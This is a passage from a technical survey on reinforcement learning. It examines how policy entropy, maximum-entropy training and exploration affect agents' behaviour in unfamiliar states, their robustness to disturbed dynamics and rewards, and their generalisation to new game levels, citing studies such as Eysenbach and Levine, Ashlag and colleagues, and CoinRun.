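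The network may not have represented the coin. Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper given the game image called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other, given only the agent's internal features, called more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where coins often lay. If a policy's features leave out what has changed, its entropy cannot reflect the change.

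In a larger comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 ways for an agent to decide when to ask for help, in 19 environments including grid mazes, video games and robot manipulation. No method was best in more than three environments, and asking at random did surprisingly well. Entropy and similar confidence scores beat a dedicated anomaly detector in 10 environments.

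Other research tries to detect unfamiliar states using signals from outside the policy. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors that use measures such as distances between states, disagreement among several models, or patterns over time. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, several scored above 0.9 out of 1. These scores are areas under a precision–recall curve, so they cannot be compared with Sedlmeier and colleagues' figures.

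### What Amidar agents did

Witty and colleagues tested behaviour in unfamiliar states directly, using their version of Amidar. Their agents were deep Q-networks (DQNs), which combine Q-learning with a neural network and explore epsilon-greedily. To put an agent in a state off its usual paths, they had a human player or another trained agent play first, or made 10 to 20 random moves, before the agent took over. To create unreachable states, they changed the game before it began, for example by moving the player's character or filling in line segments.

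In the researchers' opening example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, although it left the agent slightly closer to finishing the level. When the researchers filled in segments or moved the player's starting position, the agents mostly stood still, and many games ended before the agent had completed a segment. The changes did not make the games much harder to learn. Agents trained on games with filled segments earned 77% of the normal reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%.

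The Q-values did not indicate a problem either. In ordinary play their errors were small, some positive and some negative, but off the usual paths and in unreachable states the network always overestimated the reward it would earn.

More varied training data improved performance in unfamiliar states the most. Witty and colleagues had one agent take 50 random actions at the start of every training episode. It earned nearly twice the baseline agent's reward when it took over from human players and in all the changed games. Those random actions could not have taken it to the unreachable states, so its network must have extrapolated better from the broader data. Training for longer slightly reduced performance in unfamiliar states.

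Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran a newer test that included Amidar. They trained the PPO agents themselves and used publicly available trained agents for the other algorithms. All the agents had trained only on the original game before the researchers tested them with the player changed into a paint roller or the enemies into pigs. M-DQN is a version of DQN with entropy regularisation, i-DQN is a variant without it, and IMPALA is an actor-critic method with a larger network. The table gives scores averaged over the middle half of the games.

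| Agent | Original game | Paint-roller player | Pig enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 867 | 71 | 480 |
| M-DQN | 1,481 | 160 | 708 |
| i-DQN | 666 | 529 | 70 |
| PPO | 1,052 | 271 | 1,313 |
| IMPALA | 1,215 | 205 | 1,122 |

Entropy regularisation did not consistently help. M-DQN kept more of its score than DQN with the paint roller (11% against 8%) but less with the pigs (48% against 55%). The i-DQN agent coped well with the paint roller, which hurt DQN most, and badly with the pigs, so an agent's result on one altered game is a poor guide to how it will handle another. Across 15 games with one such change each, human players scored higher on 13 of the changed versions than on the originals, while most of the agents' scores fell sharply.

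### Taking over from another agent

Amidar agents choose from a short list of moves. For continuous actions, Lan and colleagues compared SAC, TD3 and PPO more directly, in reachable states that an agent had probably not seen. In what they call a relay evaluation, one trained agent controlled a simulated robot for a while, then a second took over. They used only the first agent's best runs, so the second always started with a robot that a good policy could keep upright.

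All the agents took their preferred action without added randomness. The table shows how often they fell after taking over from PPO agents trained in other runs. The last column shows how often those PPO agents fell when they kept control.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | No handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 48.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% | 3.9% |
| Walker2d | 14.5% | 25.0% | 70.1% | 0.0% |
| Hopper | 23.8% | 34.5% | 56.5% | 0.9% |
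| Ant | 2.6% | 10.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

SAC agents were usually best at taking over from other agents. Lan and colleagues suggest this is because SAC's entropy term encourages exploration, though the algorithms differ in many other ways and the results varied widely between agents. On Hopper, TD3 agents fell less often than SAC agents when taking over from TD3 agents. Even agents trained with the same method often failed to take over from one another. On Humanoid, SAC agents fell in 38.0% of such handovers and TD3 agents in 60.5%.

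The values from SAC's critic did partly predict whether an agent would fall. When SAC agents took control of the humanoid from other SAC agents, the critic's average Q-value was 103 in states where the new agent went on to fall and 305 where it recovered, compared with 590 in the agent's own usual states. These lower values are compatible with the overestimates in Amidar, since a value can be lower than usual and still too high.

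Broader training data again made a large difference. Lan and colleagues started some of SAC's training episodes from states the agent had reached earlier, favouring those with low Q-values. This reduced the share of humanoid handovers between SAC agents that ended in a fall from 38.0% to 5.8%, without any change to the entropy reward.

### Networks that return to random actions

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that a policy becomes random away from its data, but researchers can design the network so that it does. *XQCfD* (Palenicek, Vogt et al., 2026) does this for robots that first imitate expert demonstrations and then improve by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the method penalises the policy for moving away from the imitation policy. An ordinary imitation network can give confident but meaningless actions in states the demonstrations never covered, and the penalty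 would then keep the robot close to those actions.

Their policy network passes its features through a large set of fixed, random wave-like functions before the final layer. The result, φ(s), has almost the same length in every state, and its overlap with φ(s′) shrinks as the network's features for the two states become less alike. The final layer has a normal distribution of weights, with mean vector m and covariance matrix Σ, instead of a single set. For each part of the action, the value before the tanh function is then normally distributed:

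z ~ N( m · φ(s), φ(s)ᵀ Σ φ(s) )

Before training, m is zero and the variance is the same everywhere. Imitation changes m and Σ for features like those in the demonstrations. Where φ(s) has little overlap with those features, the mean stays near zero and the variance near its starting value. If the starting standard deviation is about 0.9, tanh turns this distribution into a nearly uniform spread of actions.

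On 11 simulated manipulation tasks, the full method generally kept the skill it had gained from imitation, while several competing methods quickly lost theirs and had to relearn it. In a task of picking up a can, the best competitors needed about a million more steps to catch up. The advantage was small when the imitation policy was weak.

Replacing the special network with an ordinary one clearly worsened the results in 6 of the 11 tasks. Random actions in unfamiliar states may explain this, but Palenicek and colleagues also found that the special network made the actor's training problem about 100 times better conditioned, and so easier to optimise. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

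Palenicek and colleagues designed the network to help the robot explore during further training and did not test whether it makes a deployed robot safer. In use, it would also fail to detect some unfamiliar states, because the random functions act on features the network has learned, not on the raw state. If those features leave out a moved coin or a new obstacle, the final layer cannot distinguish the state from a familiar one, and the policy will remain confident.

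### Switching the randomness off

When a deployed agent takes only its most probable or mean action, a policy with almost no preference among actions behaves exactly like one that is certain. The network still computes the probabilities, so a monitoring system can use them.

Switching the randomness off in Palenicek and colleagues' design would instead leave a torque-controlled robot applying almost no torque far from the data, because the mean action there is near zero. That might be a sensible default for an arm beside a table, but a walking robot would collapse.

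Whether a random action is safer than a confident wrong one depends on how harmful a mistake is and how often the agent has to act. Suppose an agent is in an unfamiliar state with four available actions, and its training gives it no useful information there. A confident policy effectively picks one action at random and then keeps choosing it. For a single step, averaged over many training runs, it does as well as a policy that acts randomly.

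Random and confident agents fare differently over several steps. Suppose one of the four actions is fatal and the other three leave the agent where it is. A random agent has a 94% chance of choosing the fatal action within ten steps, while a quarter of the confident agents die at once and the rest survive. Now suppose one action frees a stuck agent and the other three do nothing. The random agent gets out after four steps on average, but three-quarters of the confident agents stay stuck for good. Randomness therefore helps when the agent can safely try again, as it could in the Amidar games where agents stood still, and is dangerous when a single bad action is fatal.

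Designers can also give the agent a cautious action and train it to fall back on that. Kang and colleagues did this with image classifiers that predicted a reward for each possible answer: 1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, always naming the same class earns an average reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so declining is the best constant answer. A network that reverts to its best constant answer on unfamiliar images will therefore decline. For a robot, the equivalent might be to stop or call for help, but the designer would have to find an action that is safe even in situations nobody has listed, and the network would still have to detect that the situation was unfamiliar.

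## Robustness when the environment is disturbed

A trained arm can fail even when nothing looks unfamiliar to it. The puck may be heavier than it was in training, a motor may respond late, or someone may have put a barrier on the table. Researchers often measure robustness to such changes by the worst return a policy would get over a specified set of them:

robust return of π = min E[ Σ r̃(s_t, a_t) ], over all changed dynamics p̃ and rewards r̃ in the set

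The dynamics p are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. A policy is robust if its return would stay high even if an adversary studied the policy and then picked the most damaging change in the set.

Robustness in this sense always depends on which disturbances are in the set. A walking policy may cope with heavier legs but fall over when its commands arrive late. Robustness also differs from average performance over random variations, which can be high even if the policy fails badly under one of them.

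### Changed rewards: an exact equivalence

Eysenbach and Levine prove that maximum-entropy training maximises the worst-case return when an adversary can change only the rewards. For any policy that gives every action some probability, expected reward plus policy entropy equals the lowest return the adversary could cause by choosing rewards from a particular set.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give a version of the result that makes the adversary's limits easy to see. Take a single state with two actions, rewards of 2 and 1, and α = 1. The adversary may replace each reward r with r̃, provided that exp(r − r̃) averages at most 1 over the two actions. It can lower one reward only by raising the other, and large cuts quickly become expensive. The worst case for a policy π is then

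E[r] + H(π) − ln 2.

| Policy | Probabilities | Reward without changes | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the better action | 1 and 0 | 2.00 | 1.31 |
| Softmax (maximum-entropy) | 0.731 and 0.269 | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Uniform | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Against the deterministic policy, the adversary cuts the first reward by almost 0.69 and offsets this by raising the second enormously. The raise doesn't help the agent, because it never takes the second action. Against the softmax policy, the adversary does best by cutting the first reward by 0.38 and raising the second by 0.62, which makes both equal to 1.62. Every policy earns 1.62 under those rewards, so no policy can guarantee more.

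The guarantee of 1.62 applies to an agent that samples its actions. If the agent always takes its most probable action after training, as SAC agents usually do, the guarantee falls to 1.31.

Randomness also has little value here when α is small. The limit on the adversary applies to exp((r − r̃)/α), so a given cut in reward uses up more of that limit when α is smaller. At α = 0.2, the softmax policy guarantees 1.863 and the deterministic one 1.861. Ashlag and colleagues prove that the set of reward changes available to the adversary grows with α, until only the average cut is limited and a single reward can fall a long way.

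Eysenbach and Levine find the opposite in an appendix, where a larger α shrinks the set of rewards. The two results differ because Eysenbach and Levine require the exponentials to *sum* to at most 1, which forces the adversary to raise rewards by amounts that grow with α. The best policy is the same in both versions.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, give another reason to act randomly, which applies when an agent doesn't know its goal and keeps trying until it succeeds. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.8 and in the right jar with probability 0.2. An agent that always looks on the left never finds it in one case out of five. The best random policy chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, so it looks on the left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 attempts on average. Maximum-entropy training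 finds this policy if the reward for each jar is half the logarithm of its probability. But an agent that remembers its last attempt can do better without randomness by looking on the left and then on the right, which takes 1.2 attempts on average.

### Changed dynamics: a lower bound

For changes in dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove a weaker result, and it requires training on a different reward. If every reward is positive and an episode lasts T steps, the modified reward is

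r̄(s, a) = (1/T) log r(s, a) + H(s′ | s, a).

The second term is the entropy of the next state, and it can be ignored if the environment is equally random everywhere. Let J(π) be the maximum-entropy objective with α = 1, calculated in the undisturbed environment with r̄ as the reward. The worst-case return over the sets of changed dynamics and rewards is then at least T exp(J(π)).

The proof turns a change in dynamics into a change in reward. It weights each trajectory by how much more or less probable the new dynamics make it. The logarithms of these weights add up step by step, as rewards do, so the result for rewards applies. Taking logarithms inside the averages loosens the bound, so the result is no longer exact.

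The logarithm makes the agent prefer steady rewards. Suppose one plan earns 1 and then 9, and another earns 4 twice. The first has the higher total, 10 against 8. Without the entropy terms, the bound is T times the geometric mean of the rewards, which is 6 for the first plan and 8 for the second.

In practice, people train SAC on the reward they care about, not on r̄. The theorem still gives a guarantee, but for a different reward. If the environment is equally random everywhere, that reward is proportional to exp(T r̄), where r̄ is now the reward used in training. In an episode of 100 steps (T = 100), a difference of 0.1 in the training reward becomes a factor of about 22,000 in the guaranteed reward, so a high guaranteed value may mean little for the original task.

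The range of altered dynamics that the theorem covers depends on policy entropy. Eysenbach and Levine use a distance between old and new dynamics that grows when a previously likely transition becomes rare. With a finite set of actions, the total change allowed to the adversary is at least the policy entropy summed over the episode, so a larger entropy coefficient α protects against larger changes. If a wall makes a previously possible move impossible, the distance is infinite. The barrier test with the pushing arm therefore illustrates the idea behind the theorem but does not meet its conditions.

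### What the theorems take as given

Both theorems start from a policy whose action probabilities are already known in every state, and don't describe how a neural network arrives at them. A hard knock could send the puck somewhere the training data never covered, and the arm's next action would depend on how the network extrapolates. The theorems give no reason to expect that action to be sensible, or even random.

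The theory can only partly explain a trained agent's behaviour. A SAC agent may recover from a disturbance because it kept several useful options open, as the theory suggests, but also because it saw similar states while exploring or because its network extrapolated well.

### Obstacles, pushes and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine tested their predictions in simulation. In the main text, they describe the comparison on the obstacle and button tasks as SAC against TD3, but they report in the appendix that the "standard" agents in these tasks used the same SAC code with α set almost to zero. This comparison is more informative than one against TD3, because SAC and TD3 differ in more than entropy.

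- In the pushing task, they put three blocks, each 3 cm wide, roughly across the middle of the puck's path. The agent trained with α = 0.01 used many routes and often got round them. The agent with α = 0.00001 almost always hit them.
- In a button-pressing task, the high-entropy agent had learned to press the button from many different poses and coped better when the button moved. The appendix explains that the researchers shifted the button's position in the agent's observations, so this was closer to a faulty sensor than to a moved button.
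- In a peg-insertion task, they searched for the most damaging shift of the hole. Both agents succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 to 2 cm only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded, and beyond that neither did.
- In another version of the pushing task, they moved the puck in a random direction after 20 steps. Agents with different values of α all did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest α coped with larger displacements.

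The last result fits the prediction that a larger α protects against larger changes. It also means that using SAC is not enough by itself, since agents with a smaller α gained much less.

They also changed the masses of simulated robots and compared SAC with two methods that train against an adversary. With a large α, SAC did at least about as well as these more complicated methods. They then checked whether the comparison had put the two adversarial methods at a disadvantage. Raising those methods' exploration noise from 0.2 to 1.0 made no significant difference, and neither did most other changes. However, a larger network made one of them the best method on Hopper when the mass was high.

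A further test with changed rewards gives weaker evidence. SAC had a much better worst-case reward than a standard method on four control tasks. But the worst-case reward here is r − log π(a|s), whose average is the expected reward plus policy entropy. This is very close to the objective SAC is trained to maximise.

### Can added noise do the same job?

If different routes help an agent get past an obstacle, adding noise to an ordinary policy might help too. Eysenbach and Levine tested this in a two-dimensional navigation task. The agent starts near the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right within 48 steps. It receives a penalty of 10 for each step it spends in certain regions along the way.

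The maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic at the start, where it had to pass close to heavily penalised regions, and became more random in the second half of the episode. When an L-shaped obstacle absent from training was added, this policy often found a way round it, while the standard policy hit it every time.

Adding independent Gaussian noise to the standard policy's actions got the agent past the obstacle but also sent it into the costly regions. The noise was no smaller where precision mattered, so noise large enough to get the agent past the obstacle was also large enough to knock it off course earlier.

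This experiment is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of randomness under a disturbance, but it covers only noise added after training. It did not test an agent trained with action noise, which might have learned to keep a wider margin from the costly regions, or noise that persists over several steps, which might have taken the agent round the obstacle with less jitter.

### Policy entropy or state entropy?

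Random actions do not always produce different routes. Suppose an agent has two equally good routes in a 100-step episode. Choosing between them at random adds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, of policy entropy at the fork, but only once, so the average over the episode is about 0.007 nats per step. If the routes don't overlap, the same choice adds almost the full 0.69 nats to state entropy. With the same coefficient, rewarding state entropy therefore gives a much stronger incentive to use both routes than rewarding policy entropy does.

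Ashlag and colleagues prove that state entropy, like policy entropy, gives an exact guarantee against adversarial changes to the reward. The adversary exploits the states the agent visits most, rather than the actions it favours within each state, as it does under policy entropy. They also derive a lower bound for changed dynamics, which becomes looser if policy entropy is added with the same coefficient. They don't claim that the bound is tight, so this doesn't show that policy entropy is harmful in practice.

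They compared agents trained with no regularisation, with policy entropy and with state entropy. For each kind of entropy, they chose the largest coefficient that reduced ordinary performance by less than 5%. The first tests used an empty 8-by-8 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. They then changed the grid in three ways.

| Change after training | No regularisation | Policy entropy | State entropy |
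|---|---|---|---|
| Seven scattered obstacles | Poor | Slightly the best | Close behind |
| A large wall | Worse than state entropy | Worse than state entropy | Clearly the best |
| A new goal position | Worst | Better | Best |

A little randomness is enough to get around a single blocked cell. Getting past a long wall requires a different route, and finding a moved goal may require visiting a part of the grid that the old route did not pass through.

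Ashlag and colleagues found the same advantage for state entropy with the pushing arm, when a barrier blocked the puck's usual path. The policy-entropy agent mostly varied its movements around one main path, whereas Eysenbach and Levine's SAC agent had found many paths. The algorithms may explain this difference. Ashlag and colleagues used A2C for the grid and PPO for the arm. Both algorithms normally have only an entropy bonus, so the results may understate what SAC's full objective can do.

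The state-entropy agents also received some reward for policy entropy, because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained one of these agents for another two million steps with state entropy alone. Its policy entropy dropped considerably, but its state entropy and robustness stayed about the same. In this test, the variety of places the agent visited seems to have mattered more than the randomness of each action.

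### The cost of estimating state entropy

An agent can calculate its policy entropy directly from its action probabilities, but it has to estimate state entropy from the states it visits. Ashlag and colleagues do this by measuring how far each visited state is from its near neighbours. With n sampled trajectories and D state dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/D). Halving the error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and about 8.4 million times as much in 23, the number of inputs to the pushing arm. They avoided this by using only the puck's two coordinates in the estimate.

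Estimating state entropy from too few attempts, or rollouts, can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the agent measures entropy within one episode, it can raise its score by always taking the same long, winding route to the goal. It visits many cells but has no alternative when something blocks that route. Measuring entropy over many episodes rewards the agent for taking different routes on different attempts.

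In the pushing task, the researchers kept the total at 32 rollouts per batch and varied how many went into each estimate. When each estimate used few rollouts, state entropy lost its clear advantage over policy entropy and could do worse. Performance on the original task hardly changed, so testing only on that task would miss the problem.

### Where entropy cannot help, or does harm

Ashlag and colleagues prove that no entropy term can fully solve the problem of changed dynamics. Suppose the worst-case return always equalled the ordinary return plus a term that depends only on the policy and the original dynamics. If every state and action earns the same reward, changing the dynamics doesn't affect the return, so the term must be zero. Since the term doesn't depend on the reward, it must be zero for every other reward too, which would mean that changing the dynamics never lowers the return.

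This rules out an exact equivalence like the one for rewards, but lower bounds are still possible. It also explains why any exact method has to take the reward into account. A blocked corridor hardly matters unless the goal is behind it, but the policy's entropy is the same in both cases.

The same paper shows that maximising entropy can greatly lower the average return over the worst episodes, a measure of risk called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Suppose a safe action always returns 10, while a gamble returns −1,000 with probability 0.1 and about 122 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. A policy that maximises average return alone always takes the safe action, so its average over the worst 5% of episodes is 10. With α = 1, the maximum-entropy policy gambles 47.5% of the time, because the two actions have such similar average returns. Its average over the worst 5% of episodes is about −950.

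Making the bad outcome worse, and the good one better to compensate, widens this gap without limit. Ashlag and colleagues prove that such an environment exists for every α above 0, and that the result also holds for state entropy. Switching off the randomness would fix the problem in this example, because the safe action is still the more probable one, although doing so weakened the guarantee under changed rewards.

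### Robustness with the randomness switched off

Many of the benefits described so far arise because the agent samples its actions and so has several ways to succeed. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) tested agents that always take their most probable action. They also defined robustness differently, as staying out of failure states when actions become noisier than in training, regardless of the effect on return.

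Their argument starts from a version of the cliff-walking grid with a fence along the edge. The agent has three available moves beside the fence instead of four, so its policy entropy there is at most ln 3 (1.10 nats) rather than ln 4 (1.39 nats). An agent that values future entropy therefore tends to stay away from the fence, and its most probable route moves further from the cliff as α rises, similar to the detour SARSA's agent took.

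Real environments seldom have a barrier that keeps the agent from failing, but a penalty for failure can serve the same purpose. A maximum-entropy policy gives every action some probability, so no finite penalty makes it perfectly safe. Massiani and colleagues prove that a large enough finite penalty does make its most probable actions safe. The penalty needs to grow with α, the weight on the entropy reward, because a large enough α makes that reward outweigh any fixed penalty.

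They trained SAC without extra action noise on two tasks and then added noise to the deployed agent's actions:

- A pendulum starts upright and earns the most reward by leaning 40 degrees to one side, where its motor is too weak to save it from falling. Agents with a larger α stayed closer to upright, earned less reward and avoided falling under much stronger noise.
- On Hopper, a larger α also helped the agent withstand more noise, but its gait became slower. Some agents simply stood still, which is safe but doesn't accomplish the task.

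These agents acted deterministically, so the entropy reward must have changed what the network learned to do. The effect comes from the same preference for freedom of action that leads the agent to the bad state in Zhang and colleagues' toy problem. This preference helps when the states with more freedom are also the safer ones. If robustness is a concern, Massiani and colleagues advise against shrinking α towards the end of training, which many people do to improve returns.

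### Driving, humanoids and a wider benchmark

Polovina (2025) found a similar result in a small driving study, *Evaluating the Robustness of SAC under Distributional Shifts in Driving Domain*. Polovina trained SAC agents in a simple highway simulator, then reduced the number of lanes and made the other drivers more aggressive. Agents with α = 0.001 crashed in 64–71% of episodes, compared with 0–4% for α = 0.9 and 0–3% for automatic tuning. But the agents with the lowest α had also learned the original task worst, so they may have driven poorly even before these changes. The study is weak evidence because it is a bachelor's thesis with five random seeds per setting.

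For physical robots, a more common approach is to add disturbances to the training environment. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) disturbs the joint torques by an amount that depends on the robot's state. The researchers trained walking policies in one simulator and tested them in another, with soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet. They then ran the policies on TOCABI, a real humanoid, without further training. Although such disturbances may resemble action noise, they are part of the environment, so a policy that can't handle them earns a lower return.

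In a recent benchmark, *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 6 standard algorithms, including SAC and PPO, with 14 designed for robustness, under 220 kinds and strengths of disturbance. On a scale where fixed reference returns set 0 and 100, the robust methods scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest quarter of disturbances and 5.1 points higher under the most severe. Both groups performed much worse as the disturbances grew.

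The benchmark shows that SAC can benefit from more varied training. A version of SAC trained with randomly varied physical parameters did best of all the methods when the dynamics changed or commands arrived late. A PPO variant trained against an adversary did best when observations or actions were disturbed. The benchmark did not isolate the entropy coefficient, so it can't show how much SAC's entropy reward helped.

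Combined disturbances were harder still. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest method that learns by interacting with the environment and the strongest that learns from a fixed dataset under several disturbances at once, and both lost more than half their original score. Methods could also earn high returns while behaving unsafely. On a drawer-opening task with a simulated robot arm, two methods performed about equally well, but one stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

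## Generalisation to new levels and starting points

Many video games have levels that share the same rules but differ in layout and appearance. To test generalisation, researchers train an agent on a fixed set of these levels, then measure its return on new levels from the same generator without further training. The difference between its returns on the two sets is the generalisation gap. Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a random policy has no gap, so a small gap means little unless the return is also high.

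The states in a new level are usually unreachable during training, because the agent cannot change the background or move the walls of a training level. But a new starting point in a familiar level may well be reachable.

### Random actions and an entropy bonus in CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) makes the closest direct comparison of random actions and an entropy bonus on new levels. It introduces CoinRun, a game designed for such tests. Each level is generated from a seed number, so researchers can create as many as they need. The agent dies if it touches an obstacle, and the only reward is for collecting the coin.

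PPO agents were first trained for 256 million steps each, on sets of different sizes. The table gives the share of levels solved by agents with the larger of two networks.

| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| A new one every episode | 98.1% | 98.3% |

After training on 500 levels, an agent solved nearly all of them but still failed on a fifth of new ones. Cobbe and colleagues kept this training set and looked for ways to close the gap. In one test, they applied epsilon-greedy noise to the agent's actions. In another, they raised the entropy bonus above its usual coefficient of 0.01. The two changes improved performance on new levels by similar amounts. Each helped more than any of four standard remedies for overfitting:

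- L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights in the network
- dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training
- data augmentation, here random coloured rectangles that hide parts of the image
- batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals using averages over the current batch.

Some of the advantage may come from longer training. Agents with more randomness learned more slowly, so the researchers trained them for 512 million steps, twice as long as the agents with L2 regularisation. They ran each setting only three times. The standard agent already had an entropy bonus, so the test compared a larger bonus with a smaller one. The researchers had little success combining either kind of randomness with the other remedies, and could not explain why.

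The comparison also differs from one between DDPG and SAC. Cobbe and colleagues treat the random actions as part of the environment, so PPO's returns include their effects, which DDPG's targets leave out. PPO's entropy bonus is also narrower than SAC's objective.

Randomness could have helped in at least two ways. It may have taken the agents to more states, or it may have made the training levels harder for the network to memorise. The CoinRun results don't distinguish between these explanations.

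### Mazes and noise inside the network

Randomness was less effective in an earlier study of mazes. Cobbe and colleagues report that Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues found in 2018 that agents could memorise large numbers of training mazes, and that adding randomness often failed to prevent this. Zhang's team tried random starts and "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

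The two results are compatible, since the studies added different kinds of randomness to different games. In CoinRun, running right and jumping over obstacles works in most levels, and random moves make an agent practise this from more positions. The way through a maze depends on where its walls are, so practice around one route may teach the agent little about the next maze. Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on random mazes. With 16,000 training mazes, the agents solved 99.2% of those but only 87.5% of new ones, whereas the corresponding gap in CoinRun had nearly closed with that many training levels. They didn't test extra randomness in the mazes, but they expect its effect to vary a lot between environments and to be smaller where the environment is already very random.

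Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, tested whether noise can help a network generalise even if the agent never acts on it. The noise is inside the network and comes from either dropout or an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's internal summary of the state and penalises the summary for carrying too much information.

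Such noise can disrupt reinforcement learning in three ways. It can make the agent take bad actions while collecting data, and perhaps die before it sees any later rewards. It makes the critic's estimates less steady. It also makes PPO's probability ratio erratic, because the noise may differ between the policy that collected the data and the one in training. Selective noise injection therefore switches the noise off while the agent acts and whenever the critic estimates a value. The actor's update is a mixture of two gradients:

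g = λ g_without noise + (1 − λ) g_with noise

At λ = 1, the actor learns without noise too. The agent still samples its actions from the policy's probabilities in every case.

Igl and colleagues trained agents on 500 CoinRun levels and tested them on new levels of the highest difficulty. All the agents used data augmentation and a penalty on large weights. Adding ordinary dropout or batch normalisation made the results worse, but adding the bottleneck with selective noise made them significantly better. The bottleneck worked better at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 1, which suggests that the noise itself helped. Since the agents never acted on that noise, at least some of its benefit did not come from extra exploration.

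The other test used a grid of up to three rooms with a new layout in every episode. Agents with the bottleneck and selective noise solved 43% of two-room layouts and 21% of three-room layouts. Agents without the bottleneck solved fewer than 3% of two-room layouts and no three-room layouts. Switching off the noise while the agent acted hurt performance slightly in single rooms but helped in the larger layouts.

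### A new starting point in a small grid

Jiang and colleagues show that coverage can matter even without a neural network, using a 5-by-5 grid and a table of Q-values. During training, the agent always starts in one corner and has to reach another corner on the same side. It receives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal and −0.04 for every other step. In the test, it starts in a corner on the opposite side, eight moves from the goal. The best possible return is 1.88 from the training start and 1.72 from the new one. An agent that does not reach the goal within the 250-step limit gets −10.

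They compared two ways of exploring with Q-learning. One was epsilon-greedy. The other, a method based on upper confidence bounds (UCB), always takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(log t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is how often the agent has taken action a in state s, and c sets the strength of the bonus. After 1,000 steps, an action the agent has tried once gets a bonus of about 2.6c, and one it has tried 100 times gets about 0.26c. The agent therefore goes back to neglected actions until it has tried them often enough.

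The epsilon-greedy and UCB agents both soon found the best route from the training start. From the new start, the UCB agents reliably found the best route, while the epsilon-greedy agents did much worse and varied widely between runs. A badly chosen ε probably doesn't explain the difference, because Jiang and colleagues tried ten settings of each method, ran each 100 times and reported the setting with the best test results.

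The new starting cell was reachable during training, and a table can't extrapolate to unvisited cells, so the agents differed only in what they had learned about cells they could have visited. Once the epsilon-greedy agent has learned the direct route, it leaves that route only through random actions, and it would need at least four moves away from that side of the grid to reach the new starting cell. The UCB agent explores more thoroughly, yet its policy has very little entropy because it chooses at random only to break ties.

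### Exploring where networks disagree

Counting visits is impractical in games where every state is an image. For these games, Jiang and colleagues developed Exploration via Distributional Ensemble (EDE), which replaces counts with differences between several networks' predictions. Each network predicts a range of possible returns for an action, and the agent receives an exploration bonus where these predictions differ.

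EDE separates uncertainty that more data would remove from uncertainty that would remain. Suppose two networks both predict that an action will return either 0 or 10, with equal probability. They agree, so trying the action again would teach the agent little. But if one network predicts 0 every time and the other predicts 10 every time, at least one of them is wrong, and trying the action would help. The average prediction is 5 in both cases, and the overall spread is also the same, so neither measure distinguishes the two cases. The distinction matters for an agent that trains on many levels, because the same action can have different results in levels that look alike. In EDE, several copies of the agent collect data at once with exploration bonuses of different sizes, so some keep exploring after the others have settled on a good policy.

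Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a set of 16 games, including a version of CoinRun, with generated levels. EDE's median score on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the value-based method it builds on. Removing either the disagreement bonus or the variation between copies made the results worse. A version of epsilon-greedy that repeats each random action for several steps improved only slightly on QR-DQN. Noisy networks did better than the other exploration methods tested, but worse than EDE. Jiang and colleagues suggest that both noisy networks and EDE benefit from adapting exploration to what the agent has already learned.

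EDE also scored 11.7% on Crafter, a survival game with a new world in every episode, compared with 4.3% for the method it modified for this game. Crafter tests how efficiently an agent learns across many worlds rather than the gap between training and test levels.

### How familiar states help in unfamiliar levels

In the 5-by-5 grid, the agent learned about the cells it would need in the test by exploring them. This can't explain better results in levels whose states are unreachable during training. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) uses another small grid to show how exploration might help in those levels too.

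The agent has to reach the centre of a cross-shaped grid from the end of an arm. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting arm and background colour. At the end of an arm, the agent can also move directly to the end of a neighbouring arm. The test uses a background colour that never appears in training.

Suppose the task with the red background starts at the top, so the best action is down, and the task with the blue background starts on the right, so the best action is left. On the best paths, colour and position each predict the best action perfectly. An agent that trains only on these paths could learn to go down when the background is red, or to go down when it is in the top arm. Both rules would fit its training data equally well, but only the second works when the background is a new colour.

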